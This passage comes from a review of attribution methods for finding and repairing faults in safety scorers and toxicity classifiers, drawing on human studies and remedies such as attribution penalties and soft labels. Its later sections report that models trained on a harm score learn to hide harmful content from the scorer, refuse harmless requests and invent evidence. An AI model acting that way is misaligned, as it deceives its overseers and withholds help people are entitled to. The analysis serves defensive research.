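| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved accuracy but not confidence, and the explanation improved confidence but not accuracy.

In other studies, people predict what a model will do with a new input. This is closer to finding faults, because a developer who knows that a scorer gives too much weight to the word "kill" can predict which harmless prompts it will flag. According to Adebayo and colleagues, a 2020 experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues found that attribution maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but helped little in predicting its output on new images. Kaur and colleagues describe an experiment in which people could predict a model's output more easily when the model used few features. Showing them how the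 model worked did not change how willing they were to follow it, and too much detail could lead them to follow it when it was wrong.

### Rejecting wrong answers

A person can also notice that an answer is wrong without knowing what is wrong with the model. Cohen and colleagues measured this in two more experiments as the error recovery rate, which is how often participants rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one. They selected the questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten. The first experiment again used visual puzzles, with 100 people in five groups of 20. One group worked alone, one saw only the AI's answer, and the other three saw the answer with either a written explanation, a heatmap or the probability of each option.

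The AI's answer raised accuracy from 24.6% to between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among the four groups that received it. Error recovery ranged from 16.2% with written explanations to 37.5% with probabilities, but the difference between groups was not statistically significant (p = .055, just above the usual limit of .05). With 20 people per group, the experiment can't rule out a real effect, but it provides no clear evidence that heatmaps help.

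The other experiment, with 80 people, used logic questions from the American law school admission test. Here the differences in recovery were significant:

| Help given | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

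A written argument may help people with logic questions because they can check each step. This experiment did not test attributions, which list word weights and contain no argument to check. Even the best group left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

Earlier results were less encouraging. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises a study by Schemmer and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept correct advice but not more likely to reject incorrect advice. Rejecting incorrect advice matters more for someone reviewing a safety scorer's verdicts, because the review is meant to catch mistakes.

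### What a test with safety scorers would need

None of these experiments involved a safety scorer or the people who develop one, and it is unclear whether any other study has, but several of their designs would transfer well. The most useful starting point is the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, because it included a sound model, a group that saw only predictions, and a group that received no warning. Before the experiment, researchers could plant a shortcut in a text classifier, or add a hidden rule to a judge's grading instructions, and confirm with controlled edits that it changes the scores.

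Working in Kaur and colleagues' notebook would be a more realistic task than giving a rating from 1 to 5, because developers can run their own checks in it. The rearranged charts from the same study could serve as a placebo. If developers find as many faults in the model when shown false attributions as when shown real ones, the benefit comes from looking more carefully rather than from SHAP or LIME. Developers should also have to say what the fault is, as Ribeiro and colleagues' students did, and the researchers should count how often developers report faults in the sound scorer.

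Another group should get the same amount of time but, instead of attributions, a tool for making controlled edits, since that is the realistic alternative. The groups would need to be larger than in most studies so far. If 25% of developers find the fault without attributions and 50% find it with them, a study needs about 58 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

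Cohen and colleagues' design suits a different job, checking individual verdicts. Reviewers would see responses with the scorer's verdicts, some of them wrong, and the study would measure the share of wrong verdicts they overturn. This could show whether highlighting "kill" in the advice about a frozen computer makes a reviewer more likely to dismiss the false alarm or to accept it.

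## Do attributions lead to better classifiers and safer models?

Attributions can help developers repair a scorer, but in most studies of this, a plain word list or better training labels might explain much of the improvement. There is less evidence that attributions help make the scored model safer. An attribution describes what the scorer reacts to, so a developer who finds that it overreacts to "kill" can change the scorer and check the result. Training the scored model to avoid the word would also lower its harm scores, but it would not make the advice about the frozen computer any safer, because that advice was already harmless.

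### Removing words that LIME exposed

Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers without machine-learning expertise to improve the worse of their two newsgroup classifiers, which had learned from the original posts. The experiment ran as follows:

1. Ten workers each saw LIME explanations of ten posts, with ten words per explanation, and marked the words that the classifier should not use.
2. The researchers removed each worker's words from the training data and trained ten new classifiers.
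3. Five workers looked at explanations from each new classifier and marked more words, which led to 50 classifiers.
4. A final round produced 250 classifiers.

Each worker took 3.6 minutes per round on average, or just under 11 minutes for three rounds. By then, the workers had removed about 200 words. Accuracy on web pages about religion, which the workers never saw, rose above its initial 57.3%. It rose more when an algorithm chose posts that covered many important words than when the posts were random. The workers largely agreed on which words to remove. At least half of them removed 174 of the 200 words, and all of them removed 68.

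The experiment doesn't show that the gain depended on LIME, because no group worked from another kind of word list. "Posting" was so closely tied to the atheism class that a simple table of the most predictive words would probably have exposed it. Workers do seem to need a list of some kind, because in an earlier study that Ribeiro and colleagues cite, people overlooked the serious problems in the same newsgroup data even after looking at many mistakes.

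Removing words suited this classifier because it ignored word order. A guard model needs the word "kill" to recognise a threat, so the developer has to change how the model uses the word rather than remove it.

### Training with an attribution penalty

One way to do this is to penalise the classifier during training for giving credit to certain words. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, did so for identity terms such as "gay". For each training comment, they calculated the usual loss, which is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. They then calculated the attribution of each listed word with Integrated Gradients and added a penalty:

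total loss = −log p(correct label) + λ × Σ (aᵢ − tᵢ)²

Here aᵢ is the attribution of a listed word, tᵢ is its target, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The target for identity terms was 0. Integrated Gradients suits this purpose because its formula is differentiable, so the training procedure can compute how changing the model's parameters would change the attributions.

They set λ to a million. An attribution of 0.001 then adds 1 to the loss, more than the 0.69 added by giving the correct label a probability of 0.5. In effect, the classifier can give the listed words almost no credit.

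They trained a small neural network on about 96,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. With the penalty, the toxicity score of "I am gay" fell from 0.915 to 0.141, and the score of "I am straight" rose from 0.085 to 0.144.

They also tried two simpler remedies. One replaced every identity term with the same placeholder, and the other gave comments with identity terms ten times the usual weight in training. They tested each method on ordinary comments and on template sentences such as "I am ..." and "I hate ...", filled in with different identity terms:

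| Method | F1, ordinary comments | AUC, template sentences | False-alarm gap, template sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.728 | 0.885 | 2.77 |
| Extra weight | 0.739 | 0.850 | 2.90 |
| Placeholder | 0.607 | 0.930 | 0.00 |
| Attribution penalty | 0.752 | 0.952 | 0.01 |

AUC is the chance that a toxic sentence gets a higher score than a harmless one. The false-alarm gap is the sum of the absolute differences between each identity term's false-positive rate and the overall rate.

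Closing the gap took only a word list, because replacing the listed identity terms with a placeholder makes sentences that differ only in those terms identical. The penalty's main advantage is its better F1 on ordinary comments, but the size of that advantage is uncertain. The placeholder lowered F1 by 0.121 on all comments and by 0.164 on those with identity terms. It changes only comments with identity terms, so unless most comments contain them, something else must have gone wrong in training to lower the overall score so much. The penalty's gain of 0.024 over ordinary training may be noise, since the largest variance across the five runs was 0.012, a standard deviation of about 0.11.

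The average attribution of "gay" also fell, from 0.272 to 0, but this is not evidence of success, because the model was trained to bring that attribution to 0.

Liu and Avci also used the penalty in the opposite direction, setting the target attribution to 1 for known toxic words. This helped considerably when they trained on only 1% or 5% of the data, but with very little data, a rule that flagged every comment containing a listed word did even better. Liu and Avci acknowledge that someone has to write the list by hand, and that a classifier trained to ignore an identity term will also ignore it when it is used as an insult.

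### A penalty that leaves room for context

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid this last problem in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*. Their method, sampling and occlusion (SOC), uses a language model to replace the words around an identity term many times. After each replacement, SOC masks the term and records how much the hate score changes. The average change is the term's attribution, φ(w), and the penalty is α × Σ φ(w)². A classifier can therefore still use "black" in combination with particular neighbouring words, as long as the word has little effect on average.

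They took their 25 identity terms from a simple classifier that gives each word a weight, so they didn't need SOC to find them. They then trained BERT on posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. They measured false alarms on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contain the terms and that they assumed to be free of hate speech.

Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated most of the experiment with the original code. All figures are percentages:

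| Method | F1 on Gab, original | News accuracy, original | F1 on Gab, repeat | News accuracy, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 77.8 | 60.1 | 70.5 |
| Identity terms removed | 63.4 | 89.8 | 57.8 | 84.4 |
| Leave-one-out penalty | 64.1 | 89.4 | 56.5 | 90.2 |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2 | 64.2 | 74.6 |
| SOC penalty, α = 1 | 66.7 | 90.1 | – | – |

Removing the terms prevented more false alarms than the weak SOC penalty in both studies, but it also made the classifier miss more hate speech. The strong penalty looks best in the original results. It matched word removal on the news articles, and its F1 was three points higher, a larger gap than the variation over ten runs would easily explain. This is the best evidence that an attribution penalty can work better than removing a list of words.

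The repeat has no result for the strong penalty on Gab. On a second dataset, from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, Kennedy and colleagues found that the strong penalty raised news accuracy from 92.3% to 95.4%. In the repeat, the penalty lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 90.9%, while removing the terms raised it to 93.5%. Purohit and colleagues nevertheless count the Stormfront improvement as reproduced. They also tried a new set of Twitter posts, where F1 rose from 51.6 to 66.4 with the SOC penalty and to 69.1 with the leave-one-out penalty, but they did not measure false alarms on news articles in that test.

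More suitable training data can help more than either remedy. Islam and Surdeanu tried a related idea, training their large classifier with word labels, and it wrongly flagged fewer of XSTest's harmless prompts. But switching the training data from AEGIS2.0 to WildGuardMix reduced these errors much more, even without word labels.

### The soft-label study

In the training data of a classifier for chatbot responses, 82% of the non-toxic responses contained "I cannot" and 81% contained "I'm sorry". *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that models learn to treat these phrases as signs of safety, like the judges that favoured responses with an apology. The percentages alone don't prove this, because a classifier would gain nothing by using the phrases if toxic responses contained them just as often.

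Three people and three language models had labelled each of the 28,194 responses, and they often disagreed. A soft label keeps some of that disagreement. If four of the six call a response toxic, for example, the classifier can learn from a label of 0.67 instead of 1. Cheng and colleagues let a second model decide how much weight each of the six labels deserves for a given response. Training repeats three steps:

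1. Work out how the current weights would change the classifier in its next training step.
2. Test the changed classifier on 1,000 responses with verified labels, which are grouped by topic and label, and find the group with the highest loss.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce that loss, then train the classifier with the new weights.

A classifier that relies on "I cannot" will do badly on toxic responses that contain the phrase. If those responses are common in one of the groups, the method will shift weight away from the labels that taught the classifier this shortcut. The results on 2,000 test responses were:

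| Training labels | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 79.2% | 59.6% |
| Share of votes | 85.5% | 62.6% |
| Only the 1,000 verified labels, trained for the worst group | 85.0% | 67.1% |
| Learned weights | 89.8% | 77.8% |

Attribution played no part in the training, so it did not cause this gain. Cheng and colleagues used it only afterwards, removing blocks of text from a response and measuring how the classifier's output changed. In their example, the output depended on a sentence about reaching the dark web through the Tor network, and not on "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single response. They could have tested the claim more directly by adding "I cannot" to many toxic responses and comparing the old and new classifiers.

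The third row suggests that accurate labels were a large part of the remedy. A thousand verified labels produced a better classifier than majority-vote labels on 28 times as many responses, though the training method also differed.

### Lowering the score without making the output safer

A developer could also use attributions to edit what the scored model writes. In *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2024) find the words that most raise a toxicity score, for instance with KernelSHAP, and have a language model replace them until the classifier's label flips. In one example, the method first replaces a swear word with "hell" and then "you" with "they". The classifier then accepts the comment, but the second replacement has changed whom it is about. Bhan and colleagues add a step to undo such unnecessary changes.

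Their automatic test of success uses the same classifier that guided the edits, so it can't show whether the edits only exploited the classifier's weaknesses. Human evaluators also found that the method reduced toxicity. This makes sense for rude comments, where most of the harm is in the wording, but it doesn't carry over to instructions for poisoning someone. If the scored model names cyanide once and then calls it "the substance", the score may fall, but the reader can still follow the instructions.

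The problem grows when the score becomes a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes responses with high rewards more likely. Suppose that the reward is a helpfulness rating minus the harm score, or minus twice the harm score if the developer wants to be strict. With invented numbers:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harm score | Reward | Strict reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.80 |
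| Same instructions without the highlighted words | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Advice to "kill" a frozen process | 1.0 | 0.74 | 0.26 | −0.48 |
| Refusal of either request | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Both rewards score the reworded instructions above a refusal, so training teaches the model to hide the harm from the scorer. The strict reward also scores a refusal above the harmless advice, so it makes the model less useful without making it safer.

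### Early evidence from detoxified models

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), which predates guard models, found that basic methods easily improved automatic toxicity scores on RealToxicityPrompts, but the resulting models covered texts about marginalised groups and in their dialects less well. Human raters also often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained after strong detoxification.

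Some of this disagreement would occur even if the model had become safer. For example, if a scorer flags 90% of toxic texts and 5% of harmless ones, and 20% of a model's texts are toxic, then 82% of the flagged texts are toxic. If training cuts toxic texts to 1%, that share falls to 15%, and the other 85% of flags are false alarms. The scorer then gives little guidance on whether further training helps, and a developer who keeps lowering the score is mostly removing harmless text.

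*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) measured the side effects of detoxification using perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Detoxification raised perplexity a lot on toxic tweets, as intended, and a little on harmless tweets in white-aligned English. Part of the small rise probably came from training on comments and testing on tweets. Detoxification also made the models worse at harmless text in African American English and at text that mentions minority identities. The paper traces this to spurious correlations in the toxicity data.

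Attributions could have helped here before training began. If a scorer gives "yall" or "Muslim" a large positive attribution, a model trained on its scores will probably learn to avoid the dialect or the subject. The developer should repair the scorer before training the model.

### Recent work on scorers as rewards

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes similar failures in models that also process images. It distinguishes the reward a model receives in training from whether its response is correct. Its safety task combines nine public benchmarks and requires the model to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones.

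The paper names three main ways models exploit the reward: refusing harmless requests, inventing evidence and falling back on stock phrases. A model that invents evidence may rightly refuse a request but justify the refusal with something that isn't in the picture. A reward based only on the decision would not penalize this. In a separate test on charts, where the reward depended only on the answer's format, rewards rose without a matching gain in accuracy.

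*IR³* (2026) proposes a repair similar to an attribution penalty. It divides an estimated reward into a clean part and an exploitative part, which comes from features the model exploits. The developer can then train on the clean part alone, subtract the exploitative part, or cap the exploitative part with a penalty that grows while the model exceeds the cap and shrinks once it complies. The developer can also select and reinforce responses that already earn a high clean reward.

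Subtracting the exploitative part carries the same risk as penalising identity terms. If the developer classes apologies as an exploit, the model loses reward for apologising in a genuine refusal. Training on the clean part alone avoids this, but only if the two parts are separated correctly.

Some researchers instead look inside the scored model for the parts that produce toxic text. Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, point out that a part may seem responsible for toxicity when it only responds to a topic, such as politics, on which toxic language is common. When they accounted for topic in preliminary experiments with two small language models, responsibility was spread over more parts. They had not yet switched off any of these parts to see whether toxicity fell, but this approach studies the scored model directly,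 which attributions of a safety score don't do.

### An order of work

These studies support using an attribution as the first step of a repair. It gives the developer a hypothesis, for example that the phrase "I cannot" raises the safety score. The crowd workers' results suggest that explanations of varied texts are the best source of such hypotheses. The developer then tests the hypothesis with controlled edits, by adding the phrase to responses that people have labelled harmful. If the scores hardly change, the scorer doesn't need that repair.

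If they do fall, the developer can add training examples in which "I cannot" precedes harmful content, correct the labels or change the scorer. If such examples are hard to find, the developer can use an attribution penalty instead, but should compare it with simply removing the phrase, as Kennedy and colleagues did with identity terms. If the scorer is a checklist, the developer may be able to fix it by rewording a check, but should accept the new wording only if labelled outputs support it.

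The last step is to test the repaired scorer against fresh human labels, preferably on texts from another source, because the newsgroup classifier did far better on posts from its own collection than on the web pages. The sample should include harmless texts with the suspect phrase and harmful texts without it, because a repair that prevents false alarms can also make the scorer miss more harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 20% to 10% in the share of harmful responses missed, the developer needs separate samples of about 200 harmful responses for each version. Fewer are usually enough if both versions score the same responses.

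A developer who then uses the repaired scorer to train a language model needs people to label that model's new responses without seeing the scores. The prompts should include harmless requests and text in several dialects. The scorer can't provide this check because the model was trained to get favorable scores from it.
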